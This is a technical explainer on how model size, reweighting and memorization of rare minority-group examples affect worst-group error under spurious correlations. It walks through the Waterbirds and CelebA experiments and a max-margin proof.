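# Overparameterization, memorized minority examples and reliance on spurious correlations

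## Groups, spurious features and what was believed about model size before 2020

A spurious correlation is a pattern that gives the right answer for most of a model's training examples and the wrong answer for the rest. Most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background, so a model can classify most of them from the background alone. It will then misclassify a mallard in a bamboo forest. These errors occur mainly on types of examples that are rare in the training data, so a model can be accurate on average and still fail on a rare group most of the time.

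Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, reported that enlarging a model can raise its error on rare groups while lowering its average error. They attributed this to large models memorizing the rare examples and relying on a spurious feature for the rest. Whether larger models do worse on rare groups and whether memorization is the cause are separate questions, and the answer to either may depend on the training procedure and the data.

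### Groups and worst-group error

The standard test case is Waterbirds, an artificial dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs in an existing collection and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95 percent of waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or lake, and 95 percent of landbirds appear in front of a forest. The remaining 5 percent of each have the opposite background.

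In Waterbirds, the label *y* is the type of bird and the spurious attribute *a* is the type of background. A group is the set of examples with the same label and spurious attribute, *g* = (*y*, *a*), so there are four groups. The attribute agrees with the label in the two majority groups (waterbirds on water and landbirds on land), and the other two are the minority groups. The majority fraction, p_maj, is the share of training examples in the majority groups, which is 0.95 here.

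The bird is the core feature, the part of the image that determines the label in every group. The scenery is the spurious feature, which predicts the correct label in the majority groups and the wrong one in the minority groups.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, list the size of each group, and Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in the slides for the paper that introduced Waterbirds, give the error of an ordinarily trained network on each:

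| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 0.4% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 5% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 21% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 40% |

The average error of this network is 3 percent. If it misclassified every waterbird on land instead of two in five, the average would rise by less than one percentage point. Researchers therefore report the worst-group error, the highest test error over all groups:

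$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{wg}}(w) = \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y \mid g}\left[\ell_{0\text{-}1}(w;(x,y))\right]$$

Here *w* is the model, *x* is the input, and the loss ℓ₀₋₁ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the expectation is the fraction of mistakes within group *g*. Worst-group accuracy is one minus the worst-group error, which is 40 percent for the network in the table.

### Two ways to train, and what it means to fit everything

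Standard training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average training loss. Every example counts equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land together have about 1/86 of the total weight. Reweighting corrects for this by multiplying each example's loss by the inverse of its group's share of the data. A waterbird on land then has a weight of about 86 and a landbird on land a weight of about 1.4, so each group has the same total weight. This method requires group labels for all training examples, but not for test examples.

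A model interpolates when it fits every training example correctly. It is overparameterized when it is large enough to interpolate, and the term usually implies that it is much larger than that. A model can fit a photograph of a waterbird on land by using the shape of the bill, which also helps it classify new waterbirds on land. It can instead use details peculiar to that photograph, which don't help with new examples from the group. In this debate, "memorization" means the second kind of fit, and training error alone does not distinguish it from the first.

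### The four benchmarks

Three other datasets are often used alongside Waterbirds. One is CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to classify hair as blond or not blond, and gender is the spurious attribute. About 24 percent of the women and 2 percent of the men are blond.

MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs for which a model must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers wrote each second sentence to fit an assigned label, and Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) showed in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the workers' writing habits leave clues to that label. A simple text classifier that saw only the second sentence got 53 percent of MultiNLI right, while random guessing would get about a third. One clue is negation. About three-quarters of the pairs whose second sentence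 contains "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing" are contradictions.

CivilComments is a dataset of online comments labeled as toxic or non-toxic. The spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity, such as a religion or a gender. About 58 percent of toxic comments mention one, compared with 38 percent of non-toxic comments.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Smallest group | Class ratio |
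|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4,795 | waterbirds on land, 56 | 3.31:1 |
| CelebA | blond or not | gender | 162,770 | blond men, 1,387 | 5.71:1 |
| MultiNLI | entailment, contradiction or neither | negation word | 206,175 | entailments with negation, 1,521 | balanced |
| CivilComments | toxic or not | identity mention | 269,038 | toxic comments without an identity, 12,731 | 7.85:1 |

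The class ratio compares the number of examples with the most common label to the number with the least common one. It measures a different imbalance from the one between groups, but the two are easy to confuse because in Waterbirds and CelebA the smallest group also belongs to the rarer class.

The terms "majority group" and "minority group" fit Waterbirds best, because the dataset was made for them. In CelebA, "female" is the value associated with "blond", yet the largest group is women who are not blond, at 44 percent of the data. Only blond men are scarce. CivilComments has two versions. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts between training and test data, keeps the identities separate, so one comment can belong to several groups. LaBonte and colleagues, like several other teams, merge the identities into the single attribute shown in the table. Worst-group figures from the two versions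 are not comparable. For standard training on its own version, *WILDS* reports 92.2 percent average accuracy and 56.0 percent worst-group accuracy.

Small differences in worst-group accuracy may not be meaningful. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so a worst-group accuracy near 40 percent has a sampling error of almost four points. Waterbirds contains some wrong labels, which most studies leave uncorrected.

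### What researchers believed about size by 2019

Textbooks taught that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows. A model that is too small misses real structure, one that is too large fits noise, and a model with zero training error is well past the best size. Neural networks did not follow this pattern. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. A network with 1.6 million parameters still reached 100 percent training accuracy, though it did no better than chance on the test set. Trained on the true labels without explicit regularization, the same network again reached 100 percent training accuracy, but it also classified 86 percent of the test images correctly. So a network may be able to memorize its whole training set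 and still learn something that generalizes.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, combined the textbook U and the newer observations into a single curve, which they named double descent. As model size increases, test error falls, rises to a peak around the interpolation threshold (the size at which the model can just fit its training data), then falls again, typically to below the bottom of the U. They argue that a model at the threshold has very few ways to fit the data and ends up with a contorted function, whereas a larger model has many, and training tends to produce a smooth one with small weights. In their example with ten data points, the norm of the fitted weights (their overall magnitude) fell from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double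 Descent*, then found the same curve in several families of image networks and in transformers for translation, most strongly when some training labels were wrong.

The double descent peak now looks less universal than it did. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that the peak should not appear under suitable regularization and that scaling studies of language models and vision transformers generally do not show it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that double descent does not imply that a larger model is always better. But the practical lesson of 2019, that one could enlarge a network past zero training error without harm and often improve its performance, did not depend on the peak. The evidence for that lesson was error averaged over a whole test set.

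### Group DRO and its need for regularization

The 2019 paper by Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues looked at the worst group instead. Its method, group distributionally robust optimization or group DRO, replaces the average training loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{g}\ \hat{L}_g(w)$$

where $\hat{L}_g(w)$ is the average training loss on group *g*. In practice the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it while the group's loss is high, and scales the updates to the network accordingly. Reweighting, by contrast, fixes the weights in advance from the group sizes.

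Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with standard training on ResNet50, an image network, and BERT, a language model, both pretrained on other data. They varied the regularization, which limits how closely a network fits its training data, in two ways. They strengthened the L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared size of the weights to the loss, by raising the multiplier from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. They also used early stopping, ending training after one pass through the images or three through the text. Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy in percent, first on the training set and then on the test set.

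| Dataset | Regularization | Standard training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | customary | 100.0 / 60.0 | 100.0 / 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | strong L2 penalty | 35.7 / 21.3 | 97.5 / 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | early stopping | 7.1 / 6.7 | 74.2 / 86.0 |
| CelebA | customary | 99.9 / 41.1 | 100.0 / 41.1 |
| CelebA | strong L2 penalty | 40.4 / 37.8 | 93.4 / 86.7 |
| CelebA | early stopping | 14.2 / 25.0 | 85.1 / 88.3 |
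| MultiNLI | customary | 99.9 / 65.7 | 99.0 / 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | early stopping | 78.6 / 66.0 | 83.3 / 77.7 |

With standard regularization, the networks fit nearly all the training data, and group DRO brings almost no improvement on CelebA and MultiNLI. Group DRO minimizes the largest of the groups' training losses. Losses are never negative, and the average training loss is a weighted sum of the group losses, so if the average is zero, every group's loss is zero. A network that reaches zero average loss through standard training is therefore already optimal for group DRO. The objective is equally low for a network that recognizes waterbirds on land by their shape and one that has memorized the 56 training photographs of them. These networks differ in their generalization gap, the difference between a group's test loss and its training loss, but group DRO acts only on the training loss.

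Regularization changes this in two ways. It shrinks the gap, so training performance becomes a fair guide to test performance. It also prevents the model from fitting the training data perfectly, so the two objectives lead to different models. Standard training then fits the rare group poorly. Under the strong L2 penalty, its training accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds falls to 35.7 percent. Group DRO reaches 97.5 percent on the same measure, and most of that accuracy carries over to the test set. Its average accuracy was at most about three points lower than that of standard training with the same regularization.

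The remaining gap was uneven, at 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a constant to tune. This term is larger for smaller groups. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6 to 90.5 percent.

Two results in the table complicate the claim that regularization protects minorities. First, group DRO beats standard training by 17 points on Waterbirds even though both fit every training image, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that it found no improvement in this regime. A likely explanation is that networks with 100 percent training accuracy still have some loss, and the two methods can reach different networks on the way to zero loss. Second, under standard training, stronger regularization did not help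 the worst group, and it hurt on both image datasets, severely on Waterbirds. Regularization helped only when combined with an objective that takes groups into account.

Reweighting is also such an objective, at least on images. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned regularization and stopping time separately for each method, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7 percent with standard training, 88.0 with reweighting and 91.4 with group DRO. On CelebA the figures were 47.8, 83.3 and 88.9, in the same order. But on MultiNLI, reweighting was slightly worse than standard training, at 64.8 percent against 66.4, while group DRO reached 77.7.

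None of these experiments changed the size of a network. A strong penalty and a small parameter count both limit what a network can fit, but they need not have the same effect. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues took the 2019 result as a hint that adding parameters might harm the worst group, as removing regularization had. They tested this with reweighting, the simpler of the two group-aware objectives.

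## The 2020 experiments on model size and worst-group error

To test whether larger models do worse on rare groups, Sagawa and colleagues trained series of models ranging from too small to fit the training data to much larger than needed to reach zero training error. All the models in their main experiments used reweighting, which gave a blond man in CelebA a weight of about 117 and a woman who is not blond a weight of about 2.3.

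### CelebA and Waterbirds

The CelebA experiments used ResNet10, a ten-layer image network, with widths from 1 to 96. The width sets how many feature maps each layer computes. The number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width, so the largest network has several thousand times as many as the smallest. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6 percent. As the width increased, the worst-group error rose above 60 percent, which is worse than guessing, while the average error fell.

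A difference of about 35 points is far too large to be sampling noise, even with only 180 blond men in the test set. But it barely changes the average error, because blond men are less than 1 percent of the training data. If they are the worst group throughout, the extra mistakes on them add about 0.3 points to an average weighted by the training proportions. A small improvement on the other groups more than offsets that.

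In the Waterbirds experiment, the researchers trained only a linear classifier. They passed each image through a fixed ResNet18 pretrained on other photographs, then applied random projections and a simple nonlinearity to its output. They fitted the classifier, an unregularized logistic regression, to the resulting random features. Model size is the number of random features, which ranged from 1 to 10,000. The training set has 4,795 images, so the largest classifiers have more weights than examples and can fit almost any labeling.

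Worst-group error was lowest, at 26.6 percent, with 90 features. Among the models with zero training error, the best had a worst-group error of 42.4 percent. Average error again fell as model size increased.

In CelebA, a wider network may learn different features as well as fit the training data more closely, and either change could affect its error on blond men. In Waterbirds, the fixed ResNet18 provides the same information about bird and scenery at every model size, and only the classifier's ability to fit the training set changes. Worst-group error still rose with model size, so the increase doesn't depend on large networks learning worse features.

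The lowest worst-group error among the interpolating models, which had up to 10,000 features, was 42.4 percent, about 16 points worse than the error with 90 features. The increase is therefore not just the peak of the double descent curve, where a model at the interpolation threshold might do badly on every group and a larger one might recover. If there was a second descent in worst-group error, it did not get back to the small model's level within this range.

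### The same models under standard training

Sagawa and colleagues also trained the same kinds of models without reweighting. Worst-group error was then high at every size, and the small models had no advantage over the large ones.

| Dataset | Size varied | Reweighting, best small model | Reweighting, large models | Standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ResNet10 width, 1 to 96 | 25.6% | above 60% | above 50% |
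| Waterbirds | random features, 1 to 10,000 | 26.6% | 42.4% at best | about 44% |

This control shows that reweighting stops working as models grow, which is a narrower result than "larger models do worse on minorities". Reweighting greatly reduces a small model's worst-group error, but most or all of that benefit is gone once the model is large enough to fit all the training data, and its error is then about the same as under standard training. Someone who has no group labels, and so can't reweight, would gain nothing on these datasets by choosing a smaller model.

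Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) repeated the control in the same two setups in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, with similar results. They also added a second CelebA task, in which the label is lipstick and the spurious attribute is earrings. Worst-group error under standard training did not rise with model size in any of the three. On Waterbirds, it fell as they added features and stayed around 50 percent beyond 1,000 features. On the original CelebA task, it fell slightly with width, to near 50 percent. On the lipstick task, it approached 30 percent as the network widened.

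Later papers often leave out the role of reweighting. This omission is easy to make because the original title and abstract describe the harm without naming the training objective, and the abstract mentions upweighting only when it turns to remedies. Sagawa and colleagues were more explicit in their talk slides, where they attributed the harm to "models trained with the reweighted objective". LaBonte and colleagues describe the 2020 experiments as using ResNet-18 networks of varying width under class-imbalanced standard training on both datasets. This description misstates both the objective and the models. The CelebA network was a ResNet10, and the Waterbirds model was a linear classifier on top of a fixed ResNet18. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (Maity, Roy and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the finding without mentioning reweighting, then sets it beside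 the results of Pham and colleagues, who used only standard training. The two sets of results concern different objectives and agree where they overlap, but a reader of that summary would think they contradict each other.

*Importance Tempering* (2022) goes further, stating in a figure caption that overparameterization hurts worst-group accuracy under standard training as well as under importance weighting (another name for reweighting). This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 control or with the paper's own comparison table, where standard training on CelebA has a worst-group accuracy of 41.1 percent with the usual network and 76.7 percent with a larger one, WideResNet-50. The 41.1 percent figure matches the 2019 result for group DRO's baseline, so the two networks probably had different training settings, and the comparison can't show whether size helps or hurts. *Spurious Correlations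 in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) accurately says that the 2020 paper showed harm under reweighting and that the effect under standard training is less well understood.

### Synthetic data

Photographs don't allow anyone to adjust how informative the background is. Sagawa and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they could. The label *y* and the spurious attribute *a* each take the value 1 or −1, and the input consists of 100 core dimensions and 100 spurious ones:

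$$x_{\mathrm{core}} \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mathbf{1},\ \sigma^2_{\mathrm{core}} I), \qquad x_{\mathrm{spu}} \mid a \sim \mathcal{N}(a\mathbf{1},\ \sigma^2_{\mathrm{spu}} I)$$

Every core dimension is thus a noisy copy of the label, and every spurious dimension is a noisy copy of the attribute. There were 3,000 training points with a majority fraction of 0.9, so *a* equals *y* in 2,700 of them and differs in 300. The noise variances were 100 for the core dimensions and 1 for the spurious ones. Their ratio is the spurious-core information ratio,

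$$r_{s:c} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{core}}}{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{spu}}}$$

which is 100 here. A high ratio means that the spurious feature is much easier to read than the core feature. The model was again logistic regression on random features, with reweighting. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5 percent, and the large models had one of about 55 percent.

Because the distribution is known, we can interpret these two numbers by working out what an ideal classifier would do. Averaging the 100 core dimensions leaves a signal of size 1 with noise of standard deviation 1, so a classifier that makes the best use of the core feature alone is wrong on about 16 percent of each group. Averaging the spurious dimensions leaves noise with a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the attribute is always clear. A classifier that uses only the spurious feature gets every majority example right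 and every minority example wrong.

Standard training weights every example equally, so a model using only the spurious feature has a lower error (10 percent) than one using only the core feature (16 percent). Under reweighting, the minority groups have half the total weight, so using only the spurious feature is as bad as guessing. A small model that can't fit every point has to use the core feature to reduce its reweighted loss. Its 28.5 percent error is above the ideal 16 percent, but the model clearly relies on the core feature to a large extent.

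The large reweighted models' minority error of 55 percent is close to that of a classifier that combines both features in the best way for the original, unweighted data. In that classifier, the attribute shifts the log-odds of the label by ln 9, or about 2.2, while the evidence from the core feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. On a minority example the attribute points to the wrong label, and it outweighs the core feature about 54 percent of the time. The classifier's majority error is about 2 percent, and its average error is 7 percent. The large reweighted models thus did about as badly on minority examples as if the weights were not there. Some of this agreement may be luck, since a model fitted to 3,000 points won't be optimal, but it is consistent with the results of the standard-training control on the image datasets.

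### Removing the spurious signal

Sagawa and colleagues tested whether large models could do badly on small groups just because they fit noise and reweighting makes a few examples from those groups count for a lot. They removed the spurious signal from the synthetic inputs, so that nothing in the inputs revealed the attribute. Larger models then no longer had higher worst-group error.

The core feature is as noisy in this version as before, and a large model still has to memorize some examples to reach zero training error. So memorizing examples harms the minority only when the model can use an informative spurious feature for the rest of the data.

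### The majority fraction and the information ratio

Two sweeps over the synthetic data then showed when larger models have higher worst-group error. The first varied the majority fraction, p_maj. At a p_maj of 0.5, larger models had lower worst-group error, just as they usually have lower average error. As p_maj increased, the effect of size reversed, and at 0.9 larger models had much higher worst-group error, as described above.

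When p_maj is 0.5, the attribute agrees with the label as often as it disagrees, so it carries no information about the label. Setting p_maj to 0.5 is therefore a second way to remove the spurious correlation, and it gives the same result as the first. With the total fixed at 3,000 points, raising p_maj from 0.5 to 0.9 both strengthens the correlation and cuts the number of minority examples from 1,500 to 300. A model might rely more on the spurious feature because the feature is more reliable, or because there are fewer counterexamples to memorize. Varying p_maj alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

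The second sweep varied the information ratio, r_s:c. Smaller models had lower worst-group error than larger ones only when this ratio was about 1 or more, meaning the spurious feature was at least as easy to read as the core feature. At lower ratios, enlarging the model did not increase worst-group error, even though minority examples were still rare. The main synthetic experiment used a ratio of 100, far above this threshold, so it shows that the effect exists but gives little indication of how large it would be in a milder case.

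Carrying these conditions over to real data is difficult. The majority fraction can at least be counted. In Waterbirds it is 0.95, a level at which the synthetic results predict that larger models do harm. CelebA fits much less well. If its majority groups are blond women and men who are not blond, as the correlation implies, they make up only 55 percent of the training set. On the synthetic data, a fraction that low is close to the point where larger models help, yet CelebA showed the largest increase in error. The likely explanation is that the synthetic data has equal numbers of each label and two minority groups of equal size, while CelebA has one very large minority group (women who are not blond) and one tiny one (blond men). A single number such as p_maj does not capture how rare blond men are. The share of men among the blonds, about 6 percent, may be what matters in CelebA.

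The information ratio is even harder to measure, because nobody knows the noise variance of a bird or a forest in a photograph. LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA kept improving past the interpolation threshold in their class-balanced experiments, and suggested a benign information ratio as a possible reason. They did not measure the ratio, and the 2020 paper had found that overparameterization hurt worst-group accuracy on the same two datasets. To explain both results, the ratio would have to depend on the network and its pretraining as well as on the images. That is plausible, since pretraining on many kinds of objects may make it easier for a network to recognize the shape of a bird. But the ratio would then not be a fixed property of a dataset that one could look up before choosing a model size.

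### L2 regularization

The large models in these experiments could fit every training example, and the 2019 work had already shown that preventing this can reduce worst-group error. Sagawa and colleagues therefore repeated the size comparison with L2 penalties. Stronger penalties helped large reweighted models, but in some settings larger models still had higher worst-group error than smaller ones.

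The improvement makes sense given how reweighting works. To memorize an isolated example, a model must put extra weight on features that are useless elsewhere, and an L2 penalty discourages this. If the penalty is strong enough, the model leaves some minority examples unfitted. Their losses stay large, so their high weights in the objective matter again, and using the core feature becomes the way to reduce the loss with less added penalty. A weak penalty still allows memorization, and a larger model has more features to memorize with. This would explain why size can still hurt at moderate penalties. It also suggests that the number of parameters matters mainly because it affects how much the model's weights must grow to fit single examples.

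The 2020 results are a poor argument for using tiny networks. When regularization and stopping time were tuned for worst-group error, the reweighted ResNet50 of the 2019 experiments reached about 17 percent on CelebA and 12 percent on Waterbirds, both well below the best small models of 2020. This shows that a large model can do well on the worst groups, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the ResNet50 was pretrained and differs in other ways from the ResNet10 and the linear classifier.

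The remedy may not carry over to text. In the 2019 work, Sagawa and colleagues also tried stronger L2 penalties on BERT for MultiNLI, but worst-group accuracy was similar to or worse than the unpenalized model's. Early stopping did work there. The 2020 size experiments included no language data, so they don't show whether increasing model size also raises worst-group error on text.

### What the experiments establish about memorization

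Sagawa and colleagues interpret these results as a choice between two ways of fitting the data. A large model can use the spurious feature for the majority and memorize the minority, or it can use the core feature and memorize the outliers that feature misclassifies. In the synthetic data, an ideal classifier using only the core feature would leave about 476 of the 3,000 training points to memorize, while one using only the spurious feature would leave 300. If training favors the solution with less to memorize, the model will use the spurious feature. Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified linear model.

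The measurements directly support part of this account. On Waterbirds, every interpolating model correctly classified all 56 training images of waterbirds on land, but had an error of at least 42.4 percent on new images from its worst group. So large models memorized a good part of their minority examples. The controls also show that the harm does not occur without the spurious feature.

The experiments give weaker support to the claim that memorization causes the reliance on the spurious feature, because none of them changed the amount of memorization alone. A stronger L2 penalty discourages memorization, but it also limits how the model uses every other feature. A higher majority fraction leaves fewer minority examples to memorize, but it also strengthens the spurious correlation. Increasing the model's size makes memorization possible, but it also changes how training proceeds and which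 solution it reaches. A rival explanation requires fewer assumptions. Standard training favors the spurious feature at every size, as the control showed, and reweighting corrects this only while some minority examples still have a substantial loss. Once a model is large enough to fit them all, the correction fades and the original preference returns. In this explanation, memorization removes the pressure to learn the core feature, but the preference for the spurious feature was there from the start and does not come from a bias toward memorizing fewer examples.

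The two accounts predict much the same curves of error against model size, so more such curves would not distinguish them. It would help to remove the means of memorizing while changing nothing else, or to find where a trained network stores the memorized examples and disturb that part. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) did the first in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, using a synthetic setup adapted from the 2020 paper. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) attempted the second by tracing minority examples to a small set of neurons.

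## The 2020 proof that memorizing fewer examples can favour the spurious feature

In the 2020 simulations, a large model could memorize an example in ways that nobody could isolate or count. Sagawa and colleagues therefore built a linear model with separate features for memorizing. This let them measure how much a classifier memorizes each training example and prove which features it uses when it fits every example.

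### A linear model with noise features

Each input has one core feature, one spurious feature and *N* noise features:

$$x_{\mathrm{core}} \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y,\ \sigma^2_{\mathrm{core}}), \qquad x_{\mathrm{spu}} \mid a \sim \mathcal{N}(a,\ \sigma^2_{\mathrm{spu}}), \qquad x_{\mathrm{noise}} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0,\ \frac{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}}{N} I_N\right)$$

The noise features contain no information about the label *y* or the attribute *a*. The classifier is a logistic regression with one weight per feature, and *N* represents model size.

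This setup closely matches the earlier synthetic data, where averaging the core dimensions gives a single number with variance 1 and averaging the spurious dimensions gives one with variance 0.01. With these variances, the linear model and the random-features model had similar worst-group errors once both were large. They differed at small sizes, because a few random projections distort the core feature, while the linear model still has direct access to it.

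Each example's noise vector points in a random direction in *N* dimensions, and its squared length is close to $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}$. The dot product of two examples' noise vectors averages zero and has a standard deviation of $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}/\sqrt{N}$. With 10,000 noise features, a typical dot product is 1 percent of the squared length, so the vectors are almost at right angles.

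Suppose a classifier gets training example *i* wrong. Adding α times that example's noise vector to the noise weights shifts the output on example *i* by about $\alpha\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}$, and the output on any other example by about a hundredth as much. A large enough correction makes the classifier right on example *i* but does not help it classify new examples from the same group. Corrections for many examples interfere with one another, but with random signs. Their combined effect on a new example is typically proportional to $\sqrt{n/N}$, where *n* is the number of training examples, which is negligible when *N* is much larger than *n*.

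The noise weights that training arrives at are always a sum of such corrections:

$$w_{\mathrm{noise}} = \sum_i \alpha^{(i)} x^{(i)}_{\mathrm{noise}}$$

The formal definition uses the coefficients in this sum. A classifier γ-memorizes example *i* if

$$|\alpha^{(i)}| \ \geq\ \frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}}$$

which means that the example's own noise vector shifts the output on it by at least γ². The proof sets γ² to 0.9 and considers classifiers whose output on every training example has the right sign and a size of at least 1. An example then counts as memorized if its noise supplies at least nine-tenths of the required output.

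### From logistic regression to the smallest-norm separator

When *N* is large, many different weight vectors classify every training example correctly. The margin of an example, $y(w \cdot x)$, is positive when the classifier is right. The logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-\text{margin}})$, falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Doubling the weights of a classifier that gets every training example right therefore always lowers the loss, so no finite set of weights minimizes it. Only the direction of the weights can converge, and the direction alone determines the predictions, so the question is which direction training selects.

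Sagawa and colleagues define the trained classifier by adding a small L2 penalty, finding the minimum, and letting the penalty shrink to zero. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie had proved in 2004 that the direction then converges to the max-margin classifier, the unit-length weight vector whose smallest margin is as large as possible:

$$\hat{w}^{\mathrm{mm}} = \arg\max_{\|w\|_2 = 1}\ \min_i\ y^{(i)}(w \cdot x^{(i)})$$

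Gradient descent without a penalty has the same limit. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017), Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved that after *t* steps the weights equal a max-margin solution times log *t*, plus a remainder that grows much more slowly. At large margins the logistic loss is close to $e^{-\text{margin}}$, so an example's influence on the next step shrinks exponentially with its margin. Late in training, only the examples with the smallest margins still have much influence, and each step increases their margins.

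Reweighting drops out for a related reason. Multiplying an example's loss by a constant *c* gives

$$c\,e^{-\text{margin}} = e^{-(\text{margin} - \ln c)}$$

so the weight has the same effect as lowering the margin by ln *c*. In Waterbirds, reweighting gives a waterbird on land about 62 times the weight of a landbird on land, which corresponds to a difference in margin of about 4.1. This offset is large early in training. But the margins of a classifier that fits everything grow without limit, while the offset stays fixed, so it eventually makes no difference to the direction. The max-margin analysis therefore covers standard training and reweighting at once.

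*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proved a bound, for bounded weights, on the distance between the classifier's current direction and the max-margin direction. The bound has the weights in its numerator and log *t* in its denominator, so a good choice of weights can speed up convergence, but no choice changes the limit. At a rate of 1/log *t*, halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps. A classifier trained for a realistic time can therefore still be some way from the limit, and reweighting can still affect it.

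The last link in the chain is a change of scale. If a unit-length classifier has a smallest margin of *m*, dividing its weights by *m* raises the smallest margin to 1 and gives the weights a norm of 1/*m*. The largest possible *m* corresponds to the smallest possible norm. Finding the max-margin classifier is thus the same problem as

$$\min_w\ \|w\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y^{(i)}(w \cdot x^{(i)}) \geq 1 \ \text{ for all } i$$

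Any *w* that meets these constraints is called a separator.

### What each feature costs

If an example's noise has to supply an amount *c* of its margin, the required coefficient is $c/\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}$, which adds $c^2/\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}$ to the squared norm. The noise vectors are nearly orthogonal, so these terms add up across examples. The weights on the core and spurious features also contribute to the norm, but their contribution does not grow with the number of examples. In a large dataset, the smallest-norm separator is therefore close to the one whose memorization adds least to the squared norm.

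Sagawa and colleagues compare two extreme kinds of separator. The first bound, their Proposition 1, concerns separators that give the core feature no weight. With high probability, one exists with

$$\|w^{\text{use-spu}}\|_2^2 \ \leq\ \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}}$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The proof constructs such a separator with a spurious weight of 1.3125. The spurious feature has so little noise that it lies within 0.2 of its mean on every training example. All majority examples then have a margin of at least 0.8 × 1.3125 = 1.05 and need no memorization. On minority examples, the same weight lowers the margin by as much as 1.2 × 1.3125, or about 1.58. A noise contribution of 2.61 brings it back above 1. The squared norm comes to about 1.7 plus 6.8 for each minority example, divided by $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}$.

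Proposition 2 concerns separators that give the spurious feature no weight. With high probability, all of them satisfy

$$\|w^{\text{use-core}}\|_2^2 \ \geq\ \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}}$$

so their squared norm grows with the whole training set. If the core feature has a noise variance of 1, it has the wrong sign on about 16 percent of examples, in majority and minority groups alike. A positive core weight only makes matters worse on these examples, and a negative one would fail on the other 84 percent. At least about 16 percent of the distribution therefore needs memorizing, whatever the core weight. A standard bound on how far a sample can stray from its distribution carries this over to the training set. With γ² at 0.9, the constant γ₃ is about 0.13.

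The constants in the two proofs are 6.8 per minority example and 0.13 per training example, so a spurious-only separator is sure to be smaller when minority examples make up less than about 2 percent of the data. The true threshold can be much higher because the bounds are loose.

### Theorem 1

The smallest separator of all may use both features, so a comparison of the two extremes is not yet a proof. Theorem 1 covers every separator. Its conditions are strict, as the values for the smallest dataset it allows make clear:

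| Condition | In the smallest dataset allowed |
|---|---|
| $p_{\mathrm{maj}} \geq 1 - 1/2001$ | 2,000 majority examples for every minority example |
| $n_{\min} \geq 100$ | 200,000 majority examples, 200,100 in all |
| $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{core}} \geq 1$ | core feature has the wrong sign on at least 16% of examples |
| $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{spu}} \leq 1/(16 \log 100 n_{\mathrm{maj}})$ | spurious variance of at most 0.0037 |
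| $\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}} \leq n_{\mathrm{maj}}/600^2$ | squared noise length of at most 0.56 |
| $N > N_0$ | many more noise features than examples |

The limit on the length of the noise vectors ensures that memorizing examples requires a large weight norm. If the noise vectors were very long, a classifier could memorize the entire dataset with a smaller norm than it would need to use either feature.

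Under these conditions, with high probability, the max-margin classifier has

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{wg}}(\hat{w}^{\mathrm{mm}}) \geq 2/3$$

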